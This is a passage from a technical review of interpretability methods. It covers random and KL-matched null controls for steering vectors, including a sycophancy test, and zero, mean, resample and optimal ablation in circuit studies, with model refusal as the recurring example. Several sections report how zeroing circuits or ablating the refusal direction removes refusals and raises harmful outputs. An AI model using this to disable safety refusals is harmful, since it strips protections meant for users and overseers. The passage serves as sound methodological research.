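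Random vectors had less effect in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026), which concerns models that decline questions because they don't know the answer. In Qwen3-1.7B, three random directions and one direction fitted to shuffled labels left the results unchanged as long as the added vector was no longer than the activation. With a longer vector, one of the random directions removed some of the refusals. Kazei added the vector once, at the last token of the prompt, while Korznikov and colleagues added theirs throughout the conversation, so the total change can differ greatly even when the vectors have the same length relative to the activation.

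In Gemma 2 2B, Kazei tried to turn wrong answers into refusals. A fitted vector about 0.3 times as long as the activation did this for 30% of the questions, compared with 3 to 7% for two random vectors. At about 0.9 times the activation's length, the fitted vector reached 40%, but the random ones reached up to 20%. Any vector of that length could have produced most of the fitted vector's increase, so the comparison at the shorter length is more informative. But random edits don't always produce refusals. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports none in 150 attempts with random features of matched magnitude in Gemma-2-9B-IT.

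### Why equal length is not equal dose

Kazei also found that vectors of equal length can differ in strength even when they push towards the same behaviour. Adding the direction of one SAE feature at 0.46 times the activation's length made a refusal word the most likely opening for all 30 test replies. A direction taken from a classifier needed roughly twice that length. If two refusal directions can differ this much, a random direction of the same length may be a much weaker or much stronger intervention for reasons unrelated to refusal.

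One alternative is to match vectors by how much they change the model's output on unrelated prompts. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities of each possible next token before and after the edit. It is zero if the edit leaves these probabilities unchanged. A KL-matched control rescales each random vector until adding it produces the same KL divergence on unrelated prompts as adding the vector under test.

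Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, explain the difference between the two kinds of matching with a pair of approximations for small edits:

κ ≈ ½c²vᵀFv

Δs ≈ √(2κ) · vᵀ∇s / √(vᵀFv)

- κ is the average KL divergence on unrelated prompts.
- v is the steering direction and c is how far the edit moves along it.
- F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to movement in each direction. The single number vᵀFv is the sensitivity along v.
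- s is a score for the behaviour, such as the log-odds that a reply opens with a refusal, and Δs is the change in it.
- ∇s is the gradient of s, so vᵀ∇s is how much s rises per unit moved along v.

For a small edit, Δs is about c · vᵀ∇s. Solving the first formula for c gives √(2κ)/√(vᵀFv), and substituting this into the expression for Δs gives the second formula.

At its last step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits to probabilities. Moving one unit along v changes the logits, and *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that vᵀFv at this step is the variance of those changes, weighted by the tokens' original probabilities. A vector that raises every logit by the same amount has a variance of zero and leaves the probabilities unchanged, however long it is.

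Suppose the activations have two dimensions, with F = [[1, 0], [0, 0.04]] and ∇s = (3, 1). The vector under test is a = (1, 0), and the control is b = (0, 1).

| | Tested vector a | Control b |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, vᵀFv | 1 | 0.04 |
| Rise in s per unit moved, vᵀ∇s | 3 | 1 |
| **Equal length, c = 0.4** | | |
| KL divergence, κ | 0.08 | 0.0032 |
| Change in score, Δs | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| **Equal KL divergence, κ = 0.08** | | |
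| Length needed, c | 0.4 | 2 |
| Change in score, Δs | 1.2 | 2 |

At equal length, the tested vector changes the score three times as much as the control, but it also disturbs unrelated outputs 25 times as much. The larger change in score is therefore not enough to conclude that the vector is specific to the behaviour. When the two vectors disturb unrelated outputs equally, the control changes the score more.

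KL matching also has weaknesses. In the example, the control has to be five times as long as the tested vector, which in a real model might produce activations unlike any that normally occur. And two vectors that change the model's outputs equally on neutral prompts may change them by very different amounts on harmful prompts. Matched norm and matched KL rule out different explanations, and a study can report both.

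The formulas also hold only for small edits. Take a direction that raises the logits of half of a set of equally likely tokens by one per unit and lowers the others by one. The formula gives κ = 0.08 at c = 0.4, close to the exact value of 0.078. At c = 4 it gives 8, but the exact value is about 3.3. In *FishBack* (2026), the median step in simulations on a synthetic model was 82 to 1,183 times the size at which the quadratic formula stops being accurate. The formula still gave nearly the right direction for changing a concept with the least disturbance, so it can be useful for choosing a direction even when its KL value is very inaccurate. A matched control depends on the KL value itself, so it's safer to measure the divergence than to calculate it from the formula.

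### The SteerCheck experiment

Luo and colleagues measured this with SteerCheck, a test protocol published in August 2026, whose thresholds they fixed before seeing the results. They tested sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user says, rather than refusal. They fitted a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, using contrastive activation addition (CAA). This common method computes a difference-in-means vector from pairs of answers to the same question, one wanted and one unwanted.

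They added it at layer 28 and measured how far it shifted the model's logits from the sycophantic answer towards the other one, on 128 test items. They then compared it with 320 draws from each of three null families:

- **Isotropic:** directions drawn uniformly from the whole activation space.
- **Principal-subspace:** random mixtures of the eight directions along which activations vary most.
- **Sign-randomized:** directions built from the same answer pairs as the tested vector, except that a coin flip decides for each pair which answer to subtract from which.

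For every vector, including the tested one, they searched for the strength that gave a KL divergence between 0.09 and 0.11 on neutral prompts. The search never used the sycophancy scores, so nobody could tune a vector to do well or badly on the test.

The tested vector shifted the score by 4.23. It had to beat each family at p < 0.01 after Holm's correction for multiple tests.

| Null family | 95th percentile of effects | Draws above 4.23 | Adjusted p | Draws with cosine of at least 0.5 to the tested vector |
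|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 | 0% |
| Principal-subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomized | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.0156 | 25.3% |

The p-values come from the (k + 1)/(B + 1) formula. Holm's correction multiplies the smallest of the three by three and leaves the largest unchanged, so 1/321 becomes 0.0093 and 5/321 stays at 0.0156. The result would have passed if two sign-randomized draws had exceeded the tested vector instead of four. An earlier screen with 100 draws per family could not have passed under any result, because its lowest possible adjusted p was 3/101, or about 0.03.

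The isotropic draws shifted the score by 1.12 on average, about a quarter of the observed effect. Under the linear formula, their effects should average near zero, because a random direction and its exact opposite are equally likely and their effects cancel. Part of the random vectors' effect must therefore have been independent of their sign. But it would be wrong to subtract 1.12 from the tested vector's effect. That vector shifted the score by +4.23, and reversing it shifted the score by −3.90, almost the exact opposite, so only about 0.17 of its effect was independent of its sign.

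### A null that keeps the signal

The tested vector failed against the sign-randomized null, but whether this counts against the vector depends on what the null draws contain. The random sign flips are supposed to remove whatever distinguishes sycophantic answers from the others. Luo and colleagues later rebuilt every draw from its random seed and found that many still pointed roughly the same way as the tested vector. A quarter had a cosine of at least 0.5 with it, and about one in twenty had a cosine of at least 0.9. The four draws that beat it had cosines of 0.80, 0.86, 0.87 and 0.93. Each was nearly a copy of the tested vector, so they were hardly rival explanations for the effect.

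Suppose, as an extreme case, that all the answer pairs give the same difference, d. If coin flips reverse some of them, the average is still a multiple of d, but shorter. Rescaling it to match the KL divergence then restores its full strength. Every null draw is therefore either the tested vector or its opposite, so about half the draws tie with the tested vector. This null becomes harder to beat as the original signal becomes more consistent.

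For real data, Luo and colleagues estimate the spread of the cosines as

A = rms(dᵢᵀu) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

Here dᵢ is the difference for pair i, u is the tested vector scaled to length one, and rms is the root mean square over all pairs. A is the typical share of each difference that lies along the tested vector. The coin flips shrink the part along u and the whole vector by the same factor, √n for n pairs, so the factor cancels and collecting more pairs doesn't narrow the spread of the cosines. For this vector, A was 0.61 and the measured standard deviation of the cosines was 0.58. Simulations on 21 sets of stored activations, all from two related series of Qwen models, gave standard deviations from 0.44 to 0.92. The standard deviation for isotropic directions was 0.014.

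Luo and colleagues do not use this to overturn the failed result. A sign-randomized test is valid if the pairs are exchangeable, meaning that if the vector had no real connection to the behaviour, swapping the two answers in any pair would give an equally likely dataset. The rank argument behind the p-value then holds however closely the draws resemble the tested vector, but the resemblance limits which alternatives the test can tell apart.

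This seems right, and it makes passing the test more informative than failing it. A vector has to beat a demanding null to pass, and it may fail only because it was compared with near-copies of itself. The tested vector still beat 316 of 320 such draws, and p = 0.0156 would have passed the more usual threshold of 0.05. The result doesn't establish specificity at the level Luo and colleagues set, but it is poor evidence that the vector is unspecific.

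Exchangeability may be the weaker part of the defence. In every pair used to build the vector, the wanted answer began with "No" and the unwanted one with "Yes", so a coin flip that swapped the answers also swapped their first words. Even if the vector had clearly passed the test, the result would not have shown whether it opposed sycophancy or just favoured "No". Luo and colleagues say they couldn't test exchangeability across answer orders, because the order never varied. A refusal vector built from pairs in which every refusal begins with "I'm sorry" would have the same problem.

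Balancing the coin flips should reduce the overlap, as it does for shuffled harmful and harmless labels. In the extreme case above, nothing remains of d if exactly half the pairs keep their order. One could also remove the tested vector from every null draw, but the draws would then no longer be rearrangements of the same data, which the p-value needs to be valid. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing A and the cosines next to the p-value. Both can be computed from stored activations without running the model again.

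The cosines also limit what a win over random directions can show. Grouping all 960 null draws by their cosine with the tested vector gives this profile:

| Average cosine with tested vector | Average effect | Share of the tested vector's effect |
|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | −3.40 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 1.23 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 3.07 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 3.60 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 4.13 | 97% |

A direction 73 degrees from the tested vector (a cosine of 0.30) typically had almost three quarters of that vector's effect. Isotropic draws never come that close to the tested vector, so a larger effect than theirs shows that direction matters, but not that the effect is specific to the tested direction. The groups mix the three families, which differ in more than their cosines, and the profile covers one behaviour at one layer of one model.

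### Whether the test can pass at all

Luo and colleagues ran positive controls after the main experiment, using one vector that makes a model continue English text in French and another that makes its output less toxic. They tried each in Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with 512 test items, 999 draws per family and balanced coin flips. The French vector passed every part of the test in both models. The detoxifying vector passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen.

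The test can therefore detect some effects, but changing the output language is drastic, and a test that detects it may still miss a subtler change. A small departure from exchangeability would also be enough to overturn all three passes. None of them held in a sensitivity analysis at Γ = 1.10, a setting that conventionally lets the odds of a pair's two orderings differ by up to 10%.

A more direct check used artificial vectors with a known cosine to the gradient of the sycophancy score. The researchers counted a cosine level as detected if at least three of four vectors beat the 95th percentile of each of the three null families, with 100 draws per family. Vectors with a cosine of 0.20 passed and those with 0.15 did not. The tested vector had a cosine of 0.154, so a vector this closely tied to the behaviour would probably have gone undetected. A cosine between 0.05 and 0.07 was enough to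 beat every isotropic draw.

All of these figures concern the average effect, but SteerCheck also tests the items on which a vector does worst, to catch vectors that raise the average while making some answers much worse. In the main experiment, it required the seventh-lowest of the 128 effects, roughly the 5th percentile, to be unusually high compared with the null draws. That effect was −1.50, and it failed against all three families, with adjusted p-values from 0.79 to 0.97. The overall verdict was therefore negative regardless of how one judges the sign-randomized null.

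Luo and colleagues caution that they never calibrated the tail test. They used the artificial vectors only on the average, so nobody knows how large an improvement in the worst items the tail test could detect. The French vector passed, so a pass is possible, but we don't know how likely one is for a moderate effect. The tested vector failed, but it may still protect its worst items better than a random one does.

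They also tested whether the vector favoured correct answers or just disagreement with the user, which a comparison with random vectors can't show. For each of 64 new facts, they wrote one prompt in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. They tested Qwen and DeepSeek, each with two ways of scoring the answers. In all four cases, the vector moved the model towards the correct answer when the user was wrong. In three of the four, it also moved the model away from the correct answer when the user was right, as if it promoted contradicting the user in general. The results for written replies differed from the scores. According to three human raters, the vector raised the share of correct replies to mistaken users by 17 points in DeepSeek but by less than 2 in Qwen, the model with the 4.23 shift.

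### Null effects near zero

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, November 2026) at first seems to show the opposite. Raj applied CAA to four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including refusal. For each model and behaviour, Raj chose the layer where steering worked best on validation data, and then the strength that gave the largest effect without lowering accuracy too much on three benchmarks. Raj then tested the resulting 109 distinct settings, unchanged, on new examples. The score was the probability that the model assigned to the answer showing the behaviour, given two options.

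The fitted vectors moved this probability in the intended direction by 0.124 on average. At each setting, Raj compared them with 20 draws from each of three null families. Two used random directions, one matched to the fitted vector by norm and the other by KL divergence on prompts about the other six behaviours. The third, called label shuffling, is the same sign-randomized null as before. It reverses answer pairs by coin flip and rescales the result to the fitted vector's length.

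| Null family | Average null effect, range across the four models | Settings where the fitted vector beat the null's 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Matched norm | −0.001 to 0.004 | 105 of 109 |
| Label-shuffled | −0.011 to 0.009 | 79 of 109 |
| Matched KL | 0.000 to 0.014 | 92 of 109 |

Raj concludes that the effects are specific to the learned directions. The averages near zero are weaker support for this than they seem, because each coin-flip or random vector is as likely to be drawn as its opposite, so the effects would largely cancel even if every draw had a large one. Raj's scoring adds to the cancellation. It counts a change as positive only if it goes in the intended direction, and the settings include attempts both to increase and to reduce each behaviour. A disturbance that always pushed the score up, as SteerCheck's random vectors seem to have done, would count as positive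 in the first case and negative in the second.

The spread of the null effects is more informative, and the two studies largely agree on it. Raj's fitted vectors nearly always beat random directions of the same length, but they failed to beat the label-shuffled null at 30 of 109 settings. In Llama 3.1, they failed at 15 of 32. SteerCheck's cosines suggest that shuffling often preserves some of the vector's semantic alignment, whereas Raj describes it as destroying that alignment. Retained alignment would explain why this null was the hardest to beat even though its average effect was near zero. Raj did not report the cosines needed to check this.

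With 20 draws, the p-value at any one setting can't fall below 1/21, or about 0.048. The 97.5th percentile of 20 values lies between the two largest, so a vector with nothing special about it would exceed that percentile 5 to 10% of the time rather than the nominal 2.5%. Raj therefore treats these counts as descriptive, not as significance tests. KL matching succeeded in 94.7% of attempts overall but in only 82% for Mistral.

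The study offers less evidence about refusal than its size suggests, because Raj reports the controls by model and not by behaviour. We therefore can't see how the refusal vectors compared with their nulls. Raj also ran the controls only on choices between two prepared answers. When the models wrote their own replies, an AI judge scored refusal from 0 to 4. Steering against refusal lowered the average from 2.62 to 2.25, but steering towards it gave 2.51, slightly below the unsteered score. Without null vectors for these written replies, it isn't clear whether a random vector would have lowered the score as much.

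## Zero, mean and resampled values in circuit tests

Zero, mean and resample ablation can give different verdicts on the same component. Write c(x) for the component's value on prompt x, and D for a set of reference prompts. The three replacements are then:

- **Zero ablation:** c(x) → 0
- **Mean ablation:** c(x) → the average of c(x′) over all x′ in D
- **Resample ablation:** c(x) → c(x′), for one other prompt x′ from D

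Zero ablation removes all of the component's output, including any part that is the same on every prompt. Mean ablation keeps that constant part and removes only the variation between prompts. Resampling also keeps the constant part, but it substitutes a value the component actually produces on another prompt, which brings in information from that prompt.

### One component, three verdicts

Suppose component A outputs 10 on harmful prompts and 8 on harmless ones, while component B outputs 4 and 0. The model adds the two and refuses if the total exceeds 11, so it refuses harmful prompts (14) and answers harmless ones (8). D contains equal numbers of both kinds, and resampled values come from harmless prompts. Ablating one component at a time on harmful prompts gives:

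| Replacement | A's new value | Total | Refuses? | B's new value | Total | Refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 4 | No | 0 | 10 | No |
| Mean | 9 | 13 | Yes | 2 | 12 | Yes |
| Resample | 8 | 12 | Yes | 0 | 10 | No |

Zero ablation makes both components look necessary and A look more important, because the total falls by 10 when A is ablated and by 4 when B is. Mean ablation makes neither look necessary, and resampling makes only B look necessary. Mean ablation and resampling both rank B above A.

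The disagreement comes from the 8 units that A outputs on every prompt. These units help push the total over the threshold, so zeroing A is a fair way to test whether refusal depends on A's output. But zeroing A is a poor test of whether A distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones, because the 8 units carry no information about harm. Refusal directions raise the same issue, since the neutral value along a direction isn't necessarily zero.

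Ablating the component on both kinds of prompt and measuring the gap between the totals can avoid the constant part. The totals normally differ by 6. With A fixed at any value, they differ by 4, so A accounts for a third of the gap whether the replacement is zero or the mean. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) measure removal this way in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. They gave Pythia-410M prompts with different numbers of two symbols and recorded how far its preference between two answer words shifted. In one arrangement of the symbols, zeroing a single head removed 91% of the shift, while zeroing random heads from the same layer removed 2% on average.

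A large drop after zeroing a head can just reflect disruption, so a second test replaced the head's output with its mean from the opposite condition and measured whether the model's preference moved by the full shift. The change was within 3% of the full shift, averaged over the two directions. General damage would be unlikely to produce a shift of the right size in both directions. The equivalent test for refusal would replace a component's output on harmful prompts with its mean from harmless prompts, and vice versa.

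Measuring the gap fully removes the constant part only if the components' effects are additive. Refusal rates behave more like a threshold function, so the replacement value still affects them.

Mean ablation also depends on the prompts in D. For A, the mean is 9 over both kinds of prompt, 8 over harmless prompts and 10 over harmful ones. If D contains only harmful prompts, ablating A on harmful prompts changes nothing, so a component that helps to detect harm looks irrelevant.

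This matters for a small 2026 experiment on Gemma 2 2B to find the attention head behind an SAE feature that responds to repeated words. Zeroing one head in layer 12 cut the feature's activation by 57%, but replacing the head's output with its mean raised the activation by 7%. Under mean ablation, no head in the layer changed it by more than about 14%, so the apparent circuit seemed to be a product of the zeros. However, the mean came from the same test sequences, all of which contained a repetition, so it would have kept anything the head does on every repetition, just as a mean over harmful prompts keeps A at 10. A mean over sequences without repetition would have been a better test of whether the head drives the feature. The experiment did not include resampling and covered only one layer, so the link between the head and the feature remains undecided.

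### Published circuits under other ablations

The replacement value matters more in tests of whole circuits, because researchers often keep the circuit and ablate everything else. They then measure faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested three published circuits. The best known is GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), which means completing a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The score is the circuit's preference for the right name over the wrong one, as a percentage of the full model's. The circuit's discoverers had reported 87%, using mean values from similar sentences with three unrelated names.

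Resampling from those sentences gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically clear only when Miller and colleagues ablated whole heads. Ablating individual connections between heads gave higher scores, with a median well above 100% in the version closest to the original hypothesis. A score above 100% means that the circuit alone gives the right name a larger advantage over the wrong one than the full model does, which is not a better result than matching the model. Something outside the circuit must normally reduce that advantage.

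Whether a test replaces the outputs of whole heads or the values carried by individual connections can matter at least as much as the replacement value. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied circuits that copy tokens from earlier in a prompt. Keeping every outgoing connection of a circuit's components raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the connections the circuit search had selected.

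The most dramatic result came from a circuit in Pythia 2.8B for recalling which sport an athlete plays. With mean values outside the circuit, it often named the right sport, but with resampled values it scored 0%. Guessing among the three possible sports would have scored about 33%, which is roughly what the model scored when Miller and colleagues replaced everything with means. Resampling scored below chance because the values always came from an athlete in a different sport, which pushed the model towards a wrong answer. The 0% doesn't refute the original research, because it aimed to find where the model recalls the fact, not to isolate a complete circuit that could answer by itself.

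Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer whose weights implement a known program, so there should be no doubt about the correct circuit. One connection carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Zeroing the connection destroys that information but resampling preserves it, so the connection belongs to the circuit only when it is ablated with zeros. Earlier researchers had searched for circuits with resampled values but graded the results against a circuit defined by zeros. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both steps, all three search algorithms they tested recovered the correct circuit perfectly.

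In a refusal study, zeroing a component that helps the model write as an assistant on every chat prompt may stop refusals by stopping normal replies altogether. Replacing the component's output with its mean over chat prompts keeps that contribution. A researcher explaining how the model refuses at all may want to include such a component in the circuit, but one explaining why it refuses some requests and not others probably doesn't.

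### Is the mean only an approximation to resampling?

Some researchers see little use for mean ablation except as a way to approximate resampling with less compute. In their view, the ideal test would try values from many other prompts and average the outputs, and mean ablation saves work by averaging the values first. Others reply that one resampled run takes no more compute than one mean-ablated run, and that a resampled value pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer, as it did for the athletes.

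Let f(x, v) be the model's output on prompt x when the component has value v. Mean ablation computes f(x, E[v]), where E[v] is the average value. The ideal test computes the average output, E[f(x, v)], and a single resampled run gives one sample of f(x, v). If f is linear in v, mean ablation and the ideal test agree, but if f has a threshold, they can differ a lot. In the example above, mean ablation sets B to 2, a value it never takes, and the model still refuses every harmful prompt. Resampling B from random prompts gives 4 half the time and 0 otherwise, so the model refuses only 50% of harmful prompts.

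The two methods also change the activations by different amounts. Suppose a component's values have a standard deviation of σ, and a researcher replaces one value with the average over n other prompts drawn independently. The typical (root-mean-square) change is

σ√(1 + 1/n)

When n = 1, this is resampling, and the change is √2 σ. As n grows, the change falls toward σ, its value under mean ablation. Resampling therefore makes edits about 41% larger than mean ablation does, which could account for part of its greater damage even if the other prompt's information had no effect. Averaging over a few prompts gives a change between these two sizes, which may help explain why Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's score rose steadily as they averaged over more prompts.

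Passing a test with mean values is weaker evidence than passing one with resampled values. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compares mean ablation with part of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that swaps in values from other inputs wherever the proposed explanation implies that this shouldn't matter. In early experiments, the resampling condition was much harder for circuits to satisfy. The researchers kept mean ablation anyway because they judged the loss of rigour not too serious. That seems reasonable for a first test, but a circuit that has passed only this test may still fail when the rest of the model varies as it normally does.

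### The least damaging constant

If different replacement values cause different amounts of damage, one could look for the value that causes the least. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose replacing the component's value with the constant

a* = argminₐ E[L(M(x; a), M(x))]

Here M(x) is the full model's output, M(x; a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures how far apart the two outputs are. The best constant a* minimizes the average of L over the prompts.

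"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" distinguishes two ways in which ablation can do damage. Deletion removes information about the prompt that the model needs. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or as something it has never encountered. Zero, mean and optimal ablation all delete everything the component conveys about the current prompt, and so does resampling if the other prompt is drawn independently. So any damage beyond that caused by a*, the constant used in optimal ablation, must come from the value put in.

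Among replacements that don't depend on the current prompt, a* does the least damage. Any such replacement is either a constant or a random choice among constants. The expected loss from a random choice is an average of the losses from the individual constants, so it can't be lower than the smallest of those losses. This proof doesn't cover resampling from a prompt chosen to match the current one, because the resampled value can still carry information about the current prompt.

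Li and Janson found that, for the median head or MLP block in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, optimal ablation caused 11% of the loss from zero ablation, 33% of the loss from mean ablation and 18% of the loss from resampling. By their definition, most of the damage from those three methods was spoofing.

No formula gives the best constants, so researchers have to train them. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, starts from the component's mean and adjusts it for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the loss on separate validation data no longer improves. The separate data matters because a circuit test may fit a constant for every component outside the circuit, and training them together could capture part of the task.

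Optimal ablation has limits as a test of refusal. If all the prompts are harmful, the best constant may be one that always triggers refusal, which makes a component that detects harm seem unimportant. The prompts should therefore include both harmful and harmless ones. Even then, in the worked example, fixing A at any value above 7 and up to 11 reproduces every decision, as does fixing B at any value above 1 and up to 3, so neither component seems to matter by itself. But fixing both at once gives every prompt the same total, so the model can no longer distinguish harmful from harmless. Optimal ablation also can't test whether refusal depends on A's constant 8 units, because it may restore them.

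### When most of the model is replaced

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) added evidence on how much these choices affect circuit scores. It compared four IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, one found by hand and three by automated methods. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model's average preference for the right name, and 0 means it does no better than when everything is ablated.

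| Circuit | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

Edge Pruning is furthest from a perfect score of 1 under mean ablation but closest under resampling. The circuit found by hand is second closest under mean ablation and furthest under resampling. However, the comparison favours the EAP-IG and Edge Pruning circuits under resampling, because the researchers chose the sizes of those circuits by requiring a score of at least 0.85 with resampled values.

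A circuit can score close to 1 and still differ greatly from the model. With mean values outside the circuit, the circuit found by hand agreed with the model on over 99% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15% of those the model got wrong. With resampled values, it agreed on 91% and 41%, respectively. A refusal circuit could fail in the same way, by reproducing the model's correct refusals but not its refusals of harmless requests.

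Some circuits stop working when the replacement values change. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) used values from altered prompts to find circuits for completing Python documentation. With mean values instead, circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. The paper suggests that circuits are more sensitive to the replacement method when more connections are replaced.

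A study of sentiment classification fits this explanation. Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, used mean ablation to find circuits in two sizes of Llama 3.2, then used zero ablation as a robustness check. They compared each circuit with equal-sized sets of other heads, including a set whose relevance scores were near zero. Averaged over Indonesian and four related languages, the results for the 3-billion-parameter model were:

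| Test, as % of full-model accuracy | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Lost when the circuit is ablated | 30 | 16 |
| Lost when the near-zero heads are ablated | 6 | 6 |
| Retained when only the circuit is kept | 91 | 64 |
| Retained when only the near-zero heads are kept | 62 | 70 |

Ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating the near-zero heads under both methods. But when the researchers kept only one set of heads, the supposedly irrelevant near-zero heads did better than the circuit under zero ablation. The first test replaces about 53 of the model's 672 heads, while the second replaces about 620. With so many heads set to zero, the score may depend more on how the zeros affect the model than on which heads remain. The task also has only three labels, so guessing can retain a third or more of the full model's accuracy.

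Nur'aini and colleagues treat the first test as the more informative one under zero ablation. This seems right, although they apparently decided this after seeing the results. A robustness check is more convincing if researchers decide beforehand which result would count against the circuit.

### Zeros that reduce refusal by themselves

Using the same replacement value for the target and its control helps to measure the damage that the value causes, though it doesn't remove that damage. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports such a comparison for refusal in Qwen-2.5-7B. Zeroing a circuit reduced explicit refusals from 61% to under 1%, while zeroing one random set of the same width reduced them to 23%. The share of outputs that a safety classifier judged harmful rose from 33% to 89% with the circuit zeroed and to 64% with the random set zeroed. The random set reproduced about 64% of the circuit's fall in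 refusals and 56% of its rise in harmful outputs.

In Llama-3-8B, zeroing the random set reduced refusals from 55% to 38% but left the share of harmful outputs almost unchanged. In Mistral, refusals rose. The researchers tested only one random set per model, so these differences may partly reflect which components it contained. Running the ablation code with an empty set reproduced the original outputs exactly, which rules out a side effect of the code. The researchers used zeros throughout, so it is unknown whether mean values would have left Qwen's refusals intact.

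*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, a study of image models, describes two null controls that also match the size of the edit. If a block's normal output is x and its mean is x̄, mean ablation adds the difference x̄ − x to the residual stream. The first control shuffles the coordinates of this difference before adding it, and the second randomly flips their signs. Both edits have the same length as the original and enter at the same place, but no longer point in the direction of the lost information.

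In the smallest MambaVision model, replacing one block's output with the mean lowered image-recognition accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, more than for any other block. An ordinary ablation study would have ranked this block as the model's most important, but shuffled edits of the same size, which did not target what the block had computed, lowered accuracy by 1.29 points on average. Averaged over all 12 blocks, the effects of the real and shuffled edits differed by only 0.016 points. The same test was able to detect clear differences in seven of the 12 layers of another image model, DeiT-Small.

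Resampling and mean ablation gave nearly the same ranking of the 12 blocks by importance, with a correlation of 0.96. This agreement between two natural-looking replacements did not show that the ranking reflected what the blocks computed.

Replacing all six attention blocks with their means lowered accuracy by 20.6 points, while shuffled edits that preserved the alignment between blocks lowered it by 7.8 points. Each block may have had little effect by itself because the others could compensate, so the small individual effects don't show that the blocks do nothing useful.

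Refusal studies could use the same control by shuffling the coordinates of the difference between a component's output and its mean. Shuffling can be too harsh when a few coordinates are much larger than the rest, because it moves large changes into places where the model normally has small values. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the shuffled edit caused a drop of 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the real one. Randomly flipping signs keeps each change in its place but leaves about half the coordinates the same as in the real ablation, so it is a weaker control. Using both would show whether the result depends on how the null was built.

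### When the methods agree or disagree

If zero, mean and resampled values all give the same result, one unusual value is unlikely to have caused it. This agreement is especially convincing when the model switches to a specific alternative behaviour. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), researchers showed a model sums whose answers were all one too high, and the model learned to continue the pattern. They then ablated the heads that seemed to add the extra one, using zeros, means and values from ordinary addition. Each time, the model gave the correct sum for every problem, which general damage would be unlikely to cause.

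But agreement between ablation methods doesn't show that a circuit's effect is specific to one task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested circuits for six tasks in five models. For circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, the accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97. Yet with one of their two search methods, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits under zero ablation, and by 1.6 points more under mean ablation. Both methods therefore indicated that these circuits were important for many tasks. A refusal circuit could show an effect under zero, mean and resample ablation and still be a general-purpose part of the model.

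If zero, mean and resample ablation give different results, the claim should be narrowed but is not necessarily wrong. If only zero ablation reduces refusals, the component may supply a constant output that refusal needs, or the zeros may have disrupted the model. This result supports the claim that refusal is sensitive to zeroing the component, but not that the component detects harm. If the model still refuses after mean ablation but stops when the component's value is replaced with one from a harmless prompt, the component can carry a signal that changes the decision. Two checks would support that interpretation: values from harmful prompts should make the model refuse harmless ones, and swapping values between harmful prompts should leave refusals intact. Without those checks, refusals could have stopped because resampling changed the component's output more than mean ablation did.

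Small effects under all three methods don't prove that a component is irrelevant, because backup heads may take over. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested whether ablation could identify the known backup heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. The score is the probability that a true backup ranks above a non-backup head, so 0.5 is chance. Ablating one head at a time scored 0.60 with zeros, 0.75 with means and 0.69 with resampled values. A ranking that measures each head's effect when other heads are also ablated did better with every replacement value tested, scoring between 0.94 and 0.97.

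## Where the neutral value of the refusal direction lies

Ablating the refusal direction is also a zero ablation, since it sets an activation's component along that direction to zero. This assumes that zero means no refusal signal. But harmless prompts may have a non-zero average along the direction, and zero may then be a value that neither harmful nor harmless prompts normally produce.

Let μ be the model's mean activation on harmless prompts. Plain ablation computes

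x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx

Offset ablation measures the component from μ instead of from zero:

x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀ(x − μ)

Suppose harmful prompts average 12 along r̂ and harmless ones average 5.

| | Harmful average | Harmless average |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 12 | 5 |
| Plain ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Offset ablation | 5 | 5 |

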